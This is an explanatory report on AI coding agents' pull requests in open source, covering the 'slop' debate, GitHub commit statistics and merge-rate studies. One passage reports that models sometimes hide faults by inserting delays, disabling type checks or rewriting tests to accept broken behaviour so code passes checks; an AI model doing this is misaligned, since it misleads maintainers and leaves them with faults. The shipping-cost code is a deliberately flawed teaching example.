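# The quality of AI-generated code in open source: commit volume, maintainability and the dispute over "slop"

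## Pull requests, maintainers and the meaning of "slop"

Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of it, many of them on GitHub, a website where projects store their code and outsiders can propose changes. Since 2025, a growing number of those proposals have come from coding agents, which are systems built on a language model that edit files, run tests and submit the result with little human input. Developers disagree about the value of these proposals. In February 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk wrote that "AI slop" was wrecking the social contract between contributors and maintainers, who have the right to accept or refuse changes. Ashley Wolf of GitHub, which sells its own coding agent, was more optimistic in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, writing that low-quality submissions can overwhelm a project but that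 it is good news that more people than ever want to take part.

Some of the harshest critics use AI tools themselves. Mitchell Hashimoto, who leads the terminal program Ghostty, restricted AI-written contributions in January 2026 and called this "an anti-idiot stance". Hashimoto added that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

### From issue to upkeep

If a web shop's shipping calculator charges the light-parcel price for heavy parcels, a user can open an issue, a public note that reports a fault or requests a change. Someone who wants to fix the fault creates a branch (a separate line of the code) or a fork (a full copy of the project), edits the files there and saves the edits as one or more commits. Each commit records a set of changes with an author, a date and a message. The contributor then opens a pull request, a request to merge those commits into the project's main code.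 According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows reviewers the description, the commits, the discussion and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what would change.

Automated checks usually run first. Tests are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and they need attention only if they fail. Some projects set GitHub to disable the merge button until the checks pass and at least one other collaborator has approved. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* adds that only people with write access can be selected as reviewers. That rule creates the bottleneck, because anyone can open a pull request but few people can accept one.

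Maintainers don't only check pull requests for bugs. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* that they also judge whether a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture. The diff shows little of that context. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, gives an example from the Arize-ai/phoenix repository, where an agent had edited some documentation. A reviewer pointed out that a different function was more commonly used for the purpose. That function was already in the project, but in a file the pull request did not touch, so the reviewer had to know it was there.

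A volunteer reviewing a pull request has to read the change, recall or look up the code around it, perhaps run it, and write comments that the contributor can act on. When the contributor sends a new version, the reviewer has to read it again. Rejecting a submission also takes time, because the reviewer has to understand it well enough to be sure it is not worth having. Once a change is merged, the maintainers are responsible for it, even if the contributor never returns. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, wrote about agents that had rewritten curl in another programming language. He argued in the blog post *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that writing code once was never the hard part of software and that constant fixing and adjusting keeps a project alive; curl alone takes in about 11 commits a day.

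### How an agent makes a change, and what traces it leaves

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal, with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a task description. The model's reply may contain tool calls, such as searching the code for a word, rewriting a file or running the tests. The harness carries these out, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the results to the record it sends with the next query. The loop stops when a reply marks the task as finished. Because the results include error messages, an agent can keep revising the code until the tests pass.

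GitHub's agent, Copilot, can work almost entirely in public. When a maintainer assigns it an issue, it creates a branch with a name beginning "copilot/", opens a draft pull request and pushes commits to it, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes. It works in a temporary computing environment where it can run the project's tests and its linters, which are programs that check code for style and likely faults. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it is limited to one branch at a time, one pull request per task and 59 minutes per session. *AIDev*, a public dataset of agent pull requests (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), also includes a case in which a person commented on Copilot's code and the agent answered with another commit.

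According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), developers call other agents, namely OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, directly from an editor, a terminal or another program. The public record looks much the same whether the developer then spends an afternoon reworking the output or submits it unread.

Researchers identify agent pull requests by the traces agents leave. The plainest is the author's account, when the agent has its own, such as "devin-ai-integration[bot]". The branch name may begin with the agent's name, and the pull request's description may contain a stock phrase or a link to the agent's website. A commit message may also end in a "Co-authored-by:" trailer, a line that names the agent. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a case-insensitive search for these trailers, because agents capitalize them differently. None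 of these traces is enough alone. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns against relying on account names, since some agents work under the human user's login, or on the text, since one agent may quote another's signature.

Much agent work leaves no trace. Codex does not sign individual commits, which appear under the developer's login. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found markers on fewer than 2% of them. Anthropic documents a setting that lets Claude Code users reword the attribution on commits and pull requests, and its example leaves the pull request's line empty. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that tell the agent never to sign. Code that someone pastes from a chat window carries no marker either. Farrag therefore says that when AI and human work are compared, the "human" group is really the group without detected markers. If both groups contain AI-written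 code, the comparison will tend to understate any difference between AI and human work. It may also mislead in less predictable ways, because people who hide an agent's part in their work may submit different kinds of work from people who declare it.

### Code that passes its tests and is still hard to keep

Suppose this is the fix for the shipping issue, along with its test. The shop delivers to Sweden (SE) and Norway (NO), and parcels over 20 kilograms cost more to ship.

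```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    try:
        if order["country"] == "SE":
            if order["weight"] > 20:
                return 149
            return 49
        if order["country"] == "NO":
            if order["weight"] > 20:
                return 189
            return 89
    except:
        return 49

def test_shipping_cost():
    assert shipping_cost({"country": "SE", "weight": 25}) == 149
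    assert shipping_cost({"country": "NO", "weight": 5}) == 89
```

Both checks in the test pass, but they miss several problems. The last two lines of the function catch every possible error and return a price of 49, so a Norwegian order with no recorded weight is charged the Swedish light-parcel rate and nobody is alerted. An order from Denmark gets no price. The 20-kilogram limit appears twice, so whoever changes it must remember both places. If the project already keeps its rates in a table in another file, there are now two sets of prices, which will eventually disagree.

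Maintainability is how easily others can understand, change and repair code later, and this function is hard to maintain. Technical debt is the future work that such code creates. The function works today, but the hours saved in writing it will be needed when Denmark is added to the list. In static analysis, a program examines code without running it and warns of possible faults or bad patterns, also called "code smells". A common Python checker such as Pylint would warn about the catch-all error handler and the path that returns nothing, but not about the second price table, because recognizing that the table matters takes knowledge of the project. Warnings are easy to count, but they miss a good part of what a reviewer would object to.

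Other measures track what happens to code after it is merged. If a maintainer replaces ten of the function's twelve lines three weeks later, that is churn, meaning code that someone changes again soon after it arrives. One possible formula is the share of new lines that change again within a month, which here is ten twelfths. Raskin and colleagues instead use "churn" for the lines a pull request adds plus the lines it deletes, which measures the size of the change rather than what happens to it later. A revert is a later commit that undoes the whole merged change, usually because something went wrong. Churn is weaker evidence of a problem, since the maintainer may only be updating the function after the shop changed its prices.

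*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) lists a few shortcuts that developers repeatedly complain about in AI output, though a hurried person could take them too. These shortcuts hide a fault without fixing it. A model may cover up a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations finish in an unlucky order, by inserting a short delay. It may suppress an error about mismatched data types by switching off the type check, or rewrite a test so that it accepts the broken behaviour. The code then passes the automated checks, so only a human reviewer might catch the fault.

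### What people mean by "slop"

The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content produced with AI, usually in quantity. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that no formal boundary will ever separate slop from everything else, but lists three properties that typical cases share: superficial competence with little substance underneath, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applies this account to software and distinguishes slop from hallucinations and spam. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood generated by a model, and slop can contain none and still waste a reader's time. Spam serves a commercial or criminal interest, whereas slop can come from someone who wants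 to help.

In disputes about open source, "slop" covers at least four complaints, and people switch between them. The broadest is that AI wrote the code. Some maintainers reject work for that reason, with explanations as brief as "looks AI to me". But authorship and quality are separate. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) makes the same distinction for prose, instructing its annotators that AI-written text is not automatically sloppy and that people write sloppily too.

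Others use "slop" to mean any bad code. The shipping function would count as slop in this sense no matter who wrote it. Open-source projects have rejected bad code for decades, as RedMonk points out, so this use of the word adds only a suspicion about where the code came from.

A third complaint is about the person submitting the code. RedMonk defines slop as what arrives when someone pastes an issue into a chatbot and submits the output without checking whether it works. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a large compiler project, requires contributors to read and review everything a model has generated before they ask others to, and to be able to answer questions about it. Even correct code can fall short of this policy if the contributor doesn't understand it. When a reviewer asks why the code sets a particular limit, the answer then comes from the chatbot too.

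Another complaint is about the work of reviewing. LLVM uses the term "extractive contribution", from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, for a contribution whose review and merging add more work than benefit for the project's producers. Its golden rule is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. This is more precise than the common description of slop as taking longer to check than to make, which also covers useful changes. An agent can produce a correct one-line fix in seconds that takes a careful reviewer minutes to check, and most maintainers would still want the fix.

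Even on this reading, careful people disagree about what counts as slop. Stenberg reported in October 2026 that invented security reports to curl had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive, kept arriving in high volume. Stenberg does not call these slop, because the problems they report are real. Baltes and colleagues apply the word to their verbosity, because it adds reading without helping anyone assess the finding. Under LLVM's rule, Stenberg seems to be right about any report whose bug is worth the time it takes to read, though the sender could still have spared the project the padding.

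Kommers and colleagues also defend slop, up to a point, arguing that it supplies things people want but nobody would otherwise find worth making. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) summarises the critics' reply that this overlooks hidden social harms. For code, much depends on where it ends up. A clumsy script that an agent writes for one person's use takes up a reviewer's time only if it is submitted in a pull request.

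### Cheap to make, dear to check

The effort of contributing used to act as a filter. Wolf recalls that in the days of mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format the change correctly and argue for it. This didn't guarantee quality, but most people who did it had engaged with the project. LLVM's maintainers would often review anything that came in, because posting a change suggested that the person might become a long-term colleague. An agent removes most of the contributor's effort but not the reviewer's. Baltes and colleagues call the result an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, and liken reviewers' time to a common pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

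One fair objection is that the old filter also kept out people with something to offer. Another, made by GitHub, is that maintainers were coping with floods of automated scanner reports long before generative AI. Better models may also make each change quicker to check. Baltes and colleagues grant this, but reply that as long as a person has to approve any part of each contribution, total review time rises with the number of contributions. How steeply it rises depends heavily on how much checking the sender has already done. LLVM's policy cites as a good example a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that verifies changes to compiler code. Such a proof spares the reviewer much of the work.

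Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing tool tldraw, asks why a maintainer would want an outsider to write code if writing it is now the easy part. A maintainer with an agent could produce the twelve lines of the shipping function in the time it takes to open the pull request. The outsider can still contribute the knowledge that heavy parcels are shipped at the wrong price, and perhaps a test that proves it.

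### Three separate questions

Commits, pull requests and lines measure how much code agents produce, but not whether anybody needed it. Tests, static-analysis warnings, later repairs and the opinion of experienced readers each capture part of the code's quality, and the shipping function shows how far these measures can diverge. The burden on other people has to be assessed separately from quantity and quality, because a project can receive excellent code faster than its reviewers can read it, or poor code in amounts so small that nobody minds.

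The time maintainers spend on review is also the hardest of these to measure. GitHub records when a comment is posted or a pull request is closed, but not how long someone spent reading beforehand. If a volunteer studies a submission for most of an evening and then closes it without comment, the log records only the closure.

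## How many commits and pull requests agents produce

Quantity is the easiest of the three to measure, and most of the data comes from GitHub. The company's annual report on activity across its servers, *Octoverse* (2026), came out on 28 October and covers October 2025 to September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), developers and their agents made 17.9 billion pushes in those twelve months. A push is an upload of one or more commits to GitHub. The year's total was 34.3 billion commits, and projects merged 1.3 billion pull requests, about 3.5 million a day.

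In March 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of the pull requests on GitHub. By September their share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests in one month, about six times the number in March. GitHub says growth picked up around June, when models improved, agent tools spread and more agents ran in the cloud, but it does not attribute the growth to any one of these changes.

Some of the growth in commits would have happened without agents. Xu, Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, found that commits grew by about 19% a year between 2019 and 2025. The latest rise is far steeper. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives 12.9 billion commits for the previous Octoverse year, so the total grew 2.7-fold. Automated pull requests aren't new either. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes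 updates to the outside libraries a project uses, opened about 40 million in the year covered by GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), while agents opened nearly three times as many in September 2026 alone.

The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how much was not attributed to agents. If September's 110 million was a little over 40% of the total, the total was near 270 million. In March, agents accounted for about 18 million, or 17%, of some 108 million. The remainder therefore grew from about 90 million to about 160 million in six months. People are unlikely to have started writing that much more by hand. Some of the remainder is probably agent work that left no trace, and some is probably work that people did with AI help in their editors.

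### A billion commits in a year, or in a month

In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the platform had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week. He said this put 2026 on pace for 14 billion even without further growth. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that commits had multiplied by fourteen.

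GitHub's engineers later counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the total for September 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* puts the increase at sixfold. These ratios imply between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025 alone, which is more than Daigle's billion for the whole year, so that figure must have been a count of something else.

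The 986 million "commits" in the 2025 edition of Octoverse were almost certainly pushes. The same report gives an average of 82.19 million code pushes a month, which comes to 986 million over twelve months. GitHub mixed up the words again in a follow-up post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, which uses "pushes" in the title and "commits" in the text.

The 2025 report's record of nearly 100 million "commits" in August 2025 is low even as a count of pushes, since Smith reports 690 million pushes for September. The report's methodology explains most of this gap. Its figures cover only public repositories unless it notes otherwise, and private repositories accounted for 81.5% of all contributions that year. GitHub also removed bots and other automation where it could identify them.

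These figures can be checked against each other. If public repositories also received 18.5% of pushes, 986 million public pushes would mean about 5.3 billion in all. At the 2026 report's rate of 1.9 commits per push, that would be roughly 10 billion commits. GitHub's later figure for nearly the same period is 12.9 billion. The match is rough because "contributions" also include comments and reviews, but the filtered bots could easily account for the difference. The number of commits per push also varies. *Still Committing Like Crazy*, a blog post from GitHub's early years, reported an average of 5.5 commits per push on Mondays and 2.5 on Sundays.

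The Octoverse total also conflicts with two other counts, and this mismatch is harder to explain. On 20 August 2026, Fedorov (2026) wrote for GitHub in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Tsai (2026) reproduced the passage in *GitHub Outage*. Daigle's 275 million a week is fairly close to the April figure. If monthly commits never exceeded 1.4 billion from October to April or 2.9 billion from May to July, those ten months would total at most 18.5 billion. With September's 7.38 billion added, August would need more than 8 billion to bring the year to the Octoverse total of 34.3 billion. That is nearly three times the level Fedorov gave that same month. Daigle and Fedorov seem to have used a narrower count, though it is unclear what it left out.

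Xu and colleagues, one of whom works at GitHub, count close to 5 billion commits in 2025. They define these as the commit pushes that public projects send and receive, excluding automated activity that produces nothing. Some pushes may be counted twice because the total includes both sending and receiving, but even half of 5 billion is two and a half times the 986 million in Octoverse.

| Published as "commits" | Period | Source | What it appears to count |
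|---|---|---|---|
| 986 million | Sept 2024 to Aug 2025 | GitHub | Pushes to public repositories, without known bots |
| About 5 billion | 2025 | Xu and colleagues | Commit pushes sent and received by public projects |
| 12.9 billion | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | Rojas | Commits, public and private |
| 275 million a week | April 2026 | Willison, quoting Daigle | Unclear |
| 2.9 billion a month | Summer 2026 | Tsai, quoting Fedorov | Unclear, but close to Daigle's count |
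| 7.38 billion a month | Sept 2026 | Smith | Commits, consistent with 34.3 billion for the year |

It is reasonably safe to compare figures counted by the same row's method. Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion between the last two Octoverse years. From September 2025 to September 2026, they rose five- to sixfold, while monthly pushes rose from 0.69 billion to 3.35 billion. The doubling since April that Fedorov reports is also sound as a rate. GitHub claims that the year's pushes exceeded those of 2024 and 2025 combined, and EconoTimes notes that GitHub recalculated both earlier years with matching definitions for this comparison. Merged pull requests also look comparable across editions, since Rojas gives 402 million for two years earlier and the 2025 report gives 402.7 million for 2024.

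Daigle's figure of fourteenfold growth should be dropped. Measured against a baseline of 12.9 billion, a pace of 14 billion a year would mean growth of only about 10% by April. That is probably too low, because Daigle's weekly number seems to come from the narrower count. The true growth lies somewhere between 10% and fourteenfold, but the published numbers are not enough to determine where.

### The load on GitHub's servers

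GitHub has had to buy hardware to handle the extra traffic. By late August it had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage during the year. By the end of October, Tom's Hardware put the additions at 4 million cores and 160 petabytes. An outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August stopped pull requests, issues and logins around the world. Fedorov blamed demand that had outgrown critical components, and ruled out a faulty code or configuration change.

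Agents strain a system that GitHub designed for people. Developers traditionally finished a change, checked it and then pushed, but the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza writes in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (2026) that "an agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action". GitHub keeps five full copies of each repository by default, and every copy takes part in every write, so the slowest one sets the speed of a push. Adding copies would help with reads but slow down writes. Agents increase both, because each push can also trigger thousands of reads as automated tests and security scanners fetch the code. GitHub is now rebuilding its storage so that the copies have to agree only when a branch moves to a new commit. In its internal benchmarks, the new design handled up to 35 times as many writes.

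The hardware and the outage are good evidence that the surge is real, but they are a poor measure of how much software people gained from it, because storing a discarded attempt puts as much load on a server as storing a finished feature.

### What the counts leave out

An agent asked to fix the web shop's shipping function might commit after writing a test, after changing the price, after trying something else when the test fails, and after tidying the formatting. A person might make one commit for the same repair. The platform's figures may reflect some of this splitting: over the year to September 2026, commits grew more than fivefold while merged pull requests grew nearly fourfold. If the two counts are comparable, there are now at least a quarter more commits per merged pull request than before. Pull requests are therefore a better measure of agents' output than commits, although a single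 task can produce several pull requests, and a count of opened pull requests includes those that projects refuse.

The 40% share refers to pull requests, not commits or lines of code. Rojas adds that GitHub treats it as a minimum, because the company can count only the agents it detects, and Codex, for example, leaves most of its commits unsigned. However, the count is based on first drafts, so a pull request still counts as the agent's even if a developer largely rewrote it afterward.

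Counts of agent activity also depend on which events the counter filters out as noise. *GitHub Language Trends*, by the developer guenhter, ranks programming languages from a public record of GitHub events. It discards accounts with "bot" in the name, known automation such as Copilot, and anyone with more than 1,000 events in a month. It also ignores pushes to any repository with more than 100 pushes in a month. These rules suit a ranking of the languages people use, but a developer whose agent commits after every step could exceed either limit, and the ranking would then leave out the developer's own work as well as the agent's. The bot filter in the 2025 Octoverse may have excluded some agent activity in the same way.

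At GitHub's own conference, Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive in charge of its AI developer tools, acknowledged that "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." Programmers have long made the same objection to counting lines of code. GitHub reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. Reviewers therefore often have more files to check when an agent started the pull request, though the number of files doesn't measure the size or difficulty of the changes.

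According to the 2025 report, developers created 20% more pull requests than the year before, but the number of comments on issues and pull requests was essentially flat. Each proposal therefore received less written discussion on average. Reviewers may have been stretched, the changes may have been smaller and needed less discussion, or people may have reviewed carefully without writing anything down.

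GitHub also compared repositories created during the 2026 Octoverse year. Those with an agent configuration file, which sets up or instructs a coding agent, had on average eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub calls this a correlation, and it doesn't show an eightfold gain in productivity. People who write such a file usually plan to work on the repository, while the other group includes class exercises and quickly abandoned ideas. A few very busy repositories can also raise the average, and an agent that commits after each step raises the count without doing more work. GitHub had a similar problem in 2025, when it found that its Copilot agent was more active in larger, older and more popular public repositories. It called this a selection effect and suggested experiments within the same repository. Limiting the 2026 comparison to new repositories controls for age, but not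 for how serious their owners were.

### Agents' share of open-source work

Most of the activity in Octoverse may have little to do with open source. The 2026 totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot see, so volunteers never have to review pull requests there. In a one-person project, the person who instructed the agent may also be the only reviewer.

AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) estimates agents' share of pull requests in only the million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, regards as critical because much other software depends on them. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex co-authored 2% of pull requests in these repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. GitHub's platform-wide figure was already 17% in March.

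Both figures can be right. Suppose public projects receive 18.5% of all pull requests, the same as their share of contributions in 2025, and agents write 10% of those. If agents write 47% of the private ones, their overall share is 40%. Differences in method could also explain part of the gap, because AI World looked for co-authors and GitHub has access to internal records. Critical projects also aren't typical of open source. They tend to have stricter review than hobby projects, and agents may be more common elsewhere.

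Rojas reports 2.5 billion contributions to public projects in the 2026 Octoverse year, more than double the previous total. In the critical repositories, pull requests without an agent as co-author also rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then fell for two months in a row from March. AI World suspects that generative AI helped with many of these pull requests too. It calculates that agents would overtake people within a year at the current pace, but calls this seemingly unrealistic.

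If those totals are monthly, a 10% share means roughly 40,000 agent pull requests a month across a million of the most important open-source repositories. That is a tiny part of the 110 million that agents opened on GitHub in September, even allowing for growth over the summer. It can still be a lot for maintainers to read, since many of these codebases have just one or two.

The volume has also grown faster than the research on it. The AIDev dataset holds close to a million agent pull requests from 2024 and 2025. At September's rate, agents open that many in less than seven hours.

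## Whether agent pull requests are accepted, and what acceptance shows

Most comparisons based on 2025 data found that projects merged a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones. The gap was 7 percentage points in one study and more than 40 for one agent in another, though in one sample Codex had a higher merge rate than people. Merge rates are an imperfect measure of quality, because the person with write access who has to approve each merge is often the one who set the agent to work.

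### How AIDev finds agent pull requests

Most of these studies draw on the AIDev dataset, which usually relies on a single marker to identify each agent's pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) identifies Codex, Cursor and Copilot by branch name, Devin by account, and Claude Code by the co-author line in the pull request's text.

The current version of Li and colleagues' dataset covers 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on 1 August 2025. It includes reviews, comments and code changes for only 33,596 of those pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). Most studies use this smaller set. Codex accounts for 21,799 of its pull requests and Claude Code for 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, so any average across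 the set mainly reflects Codex.

AIDev probably undercounts Claude Code pull requests. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for a different phrase, "Generated with Claude Code", and found 797 pull requests from about nine weeks in repositories with at least 10 stars. The first version of AIDev had only 1,509 Claude Code pull requests from all of GitHub over about four months.

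*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIDev also leaves out projects that ban AI contributions. Its merge rates therefore exclude decisions by the maintainers most opposed to agent code. The 6,618 human pull requests used for comparison date from the first version of the dataset, which took them from repositories with at least 500 stars, whereas the agent pull requests now come from any repository with more than 100. Some differences between the two groups may therefore be differences between larger and smaller projects.

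### Merge rates by agent

In the first version of AIDev, projects had merged 76.8% of human pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's and 38.2% of Copilot's. These rates count open pull requests as not merged, and nearly 30% of Copilot's were still open when data collection ended, compared with 7% of human ones. Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's rate to 54%.

Later studies count only closed pull requests, but they select them differently. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 from 489 popular Python projects.

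| Share merged | Li and colleagues (2025), all | Same, closed only | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, raw | Same, adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 78% | 90% | 74% |
| Cursor | 51% | 70% | 75% | 54% | 64% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 68% | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 62% | 38% | 43% |
| People | 77% | 83% | not given | about 85% | not given |

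The last two columns show how much the choice of projects matters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a model that gives each project its own baseline, then estimated each agent's acceptance rate in a typical project. Codex drops from 90% to 74% and Claude Code rises from 76% to 84%. The adjusted difference between the two is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that Claude Code is better, but Codex's drop shows that its 90% depended heavily on which projects people used it in. Codex had about 22 pull requests per project in this sample and Claude Code about four, so a few busy projects that merge nearly everything could have raised Codex's raw rate.

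### Easy tasks and willing projects

Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 82% of agents' documentation changes but only 66% of their new features and 55% of their performance improvements. In the first AIDev sample, projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. An error in documentation is unlikely to break the program, so reviewers may be less strict about these changes.

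An agent can therefore look better by doing easier work. Suppose two agents open 100 pull requests each:

| | Documentation merged | Features merged | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80% |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 70% |

Agent B does better on both kinds of task, yet Agent A leads by ten points overall because most of its work was documentation.

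In the real data, projects merged 64.7% of Devin's pull requests for tests and 59.6% of Codex's, although Codex led by 16 points overall. But the mix of tasks probably explains little of the gaps in the larger table. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests in the first AIDev sample and 8% of people's. If the merge rate for documentation is 16 points higher than for other work, Codex's larger share of documentation would raise its overall rate by only about two points. Codex also led on bug fixes alone, where projects merged 83% of its pull requests and 46% of Devin's.

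Whether an agent's pull request is merged seems to depend more on the project than on the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) modelled which of 1,102 closed performance fixes by agents were merged. The best predictors were the project's history with agent pull requests, including how many it had merged before, and the author's relationship to the project. Among the properties of the code, only the share of deleted lines had a stable effect. Popular projects appeared stricter only when the model left out their earlier merge rates.

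### The same people with and without Claude Code

Watanabe and colleagues controlled better for differences between projects and people by matching 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects with 567 that the same contributors had made to the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. A contributor's reputation can't easily explain this gap, but the choice of task might, since 18.8% of a sample of the merged Claude Code pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. The high rates suggest that the projects already trusted these contributors, so a stranger using Claude Code might do much worse.

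Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code ones and 58.5% of the human ones were accepted "without revision", a difference that was not statistically significant. A pull request counted as unrevised if it had only one commit. This measure doesn't capture any rewriting the developer did before opening the pull request, and it seems to count a pull request opened with three commits as revised even if nobody changed it afterwards.

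The other 214 changed between submission and merging. Nearly half of them received bug fixes, 27% restructuring and 23% style changes. In one, a developer made failed file operations fatal errors instead of warnings, because the agent's version would have continued with possibly corrupted data. Claude co-authored commits in 41% of the revised pull requests, so people didn't do all of this work by hand.

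### The size and shape of the changes

Watanabe and colleagues also found that a typical Claude Code pull request added 48 lines, twice as many as a human one. Its description was 355 words long, compared with 56, which gave reviewers more to read before they reached the code. In a sample of merged pull requests, about 40% of Claude Code's served more than one purpose, such as adding a feature and its tests, compared with 12% for people. Combining purposes makes a change harder to review, even when the additions are welcome, as tests are.

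Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size. They compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found that the human changes were larger and more spread out. Cliff's delta for this comparison is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 if every human pull request exceeds every agent one. It was 0.54 for commits, 0.45 for files touched and 0.28 for lines added.

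The result for commits needs particular caution because Ogenrwot and Businge report 440,295 commits in their agent sample, but the whole AIDev subset with detailed records has only 88,576. They may have counted a commit once for every file it changed.

The gap in size also shrinks when the pull requests come from the same projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans, matched by project and period, and found negligible differences in commits, files and lines. But Claude Code's pull requests were somewhat larger than the matched human ones and Copilot's were somewhat smaller, which would explain why a study of Claude Code alone found big changes. These differences make it hard to generalize about the size of agent pull requests.

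Ogenrwot and Businge also tested whether descriptions match the code. They used a language model to turn each description and its code changes into two lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Agents averaged 0.936 out of 1 and people 0.929, and agents also scored slightly higher on three other measures. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents routinely describe changes they haven't made. But without scores for deliberately mismatched pairs, it is unclear how good 0.936 is. A description can also match the code closely without telling the reviewer why the change is needed, which is often harder to work out.

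### Who approves the merge

According to Yoshioka and colleagues, the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent cases and 57.6% of merged human ones. The share of agent pull requests merged by the person who assigned the task is probably higher than 77.5%, because Copilot and Devin submit from their own accounts. A developer who gives Devin a task and then merges the result is therefore counted as a second person.

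Self-merging was also by far the strongest predictor of acceptance in the study's models, multiplying the odds of a merge by about 5,400 for agent pull requests. That number is too large to take literally, because the unmerged group included pull requests that were still open. Nobody had merged or closed these, so whether a pull request was self-merged partly restates whether it was merged at all. The 77.5% figure doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that most of these merges were not cases of someone independently checking and accepting an outsider's work.

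Many merges also happen too fast for a careful reading. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation. Some of these merges may have been automatic, and some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request. Human pull requests often skip formal review too. In the first AIDev sample, 75% of them had no recorded review, compared with 58% of agent pull requests.

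When an agent's pull request is reviewed, the reviewer may be another program. Bots reviewed Copilot's pull requests more often than those of other agents, and 91% of those bot reviews came from Copilot's own reviewing tool. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research by He and colleagues in which automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted these agents.

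A merge therefore shows that someone with write access was willing to accept the code, but it is not an independent judgment of the code's quality. Tracking the code after the merge, or asking maintainers to grade it in an experiment, comes closer to such a judgment.

### Why projects refuse agent pull requests

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests by hand, all with some human comment and from projects with at least 500 stars. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejections were clearly due to the agent's failure, where, for example, tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were due to the project's workflow: someone else had already made the change, the pull request was only a trial, or it had become inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

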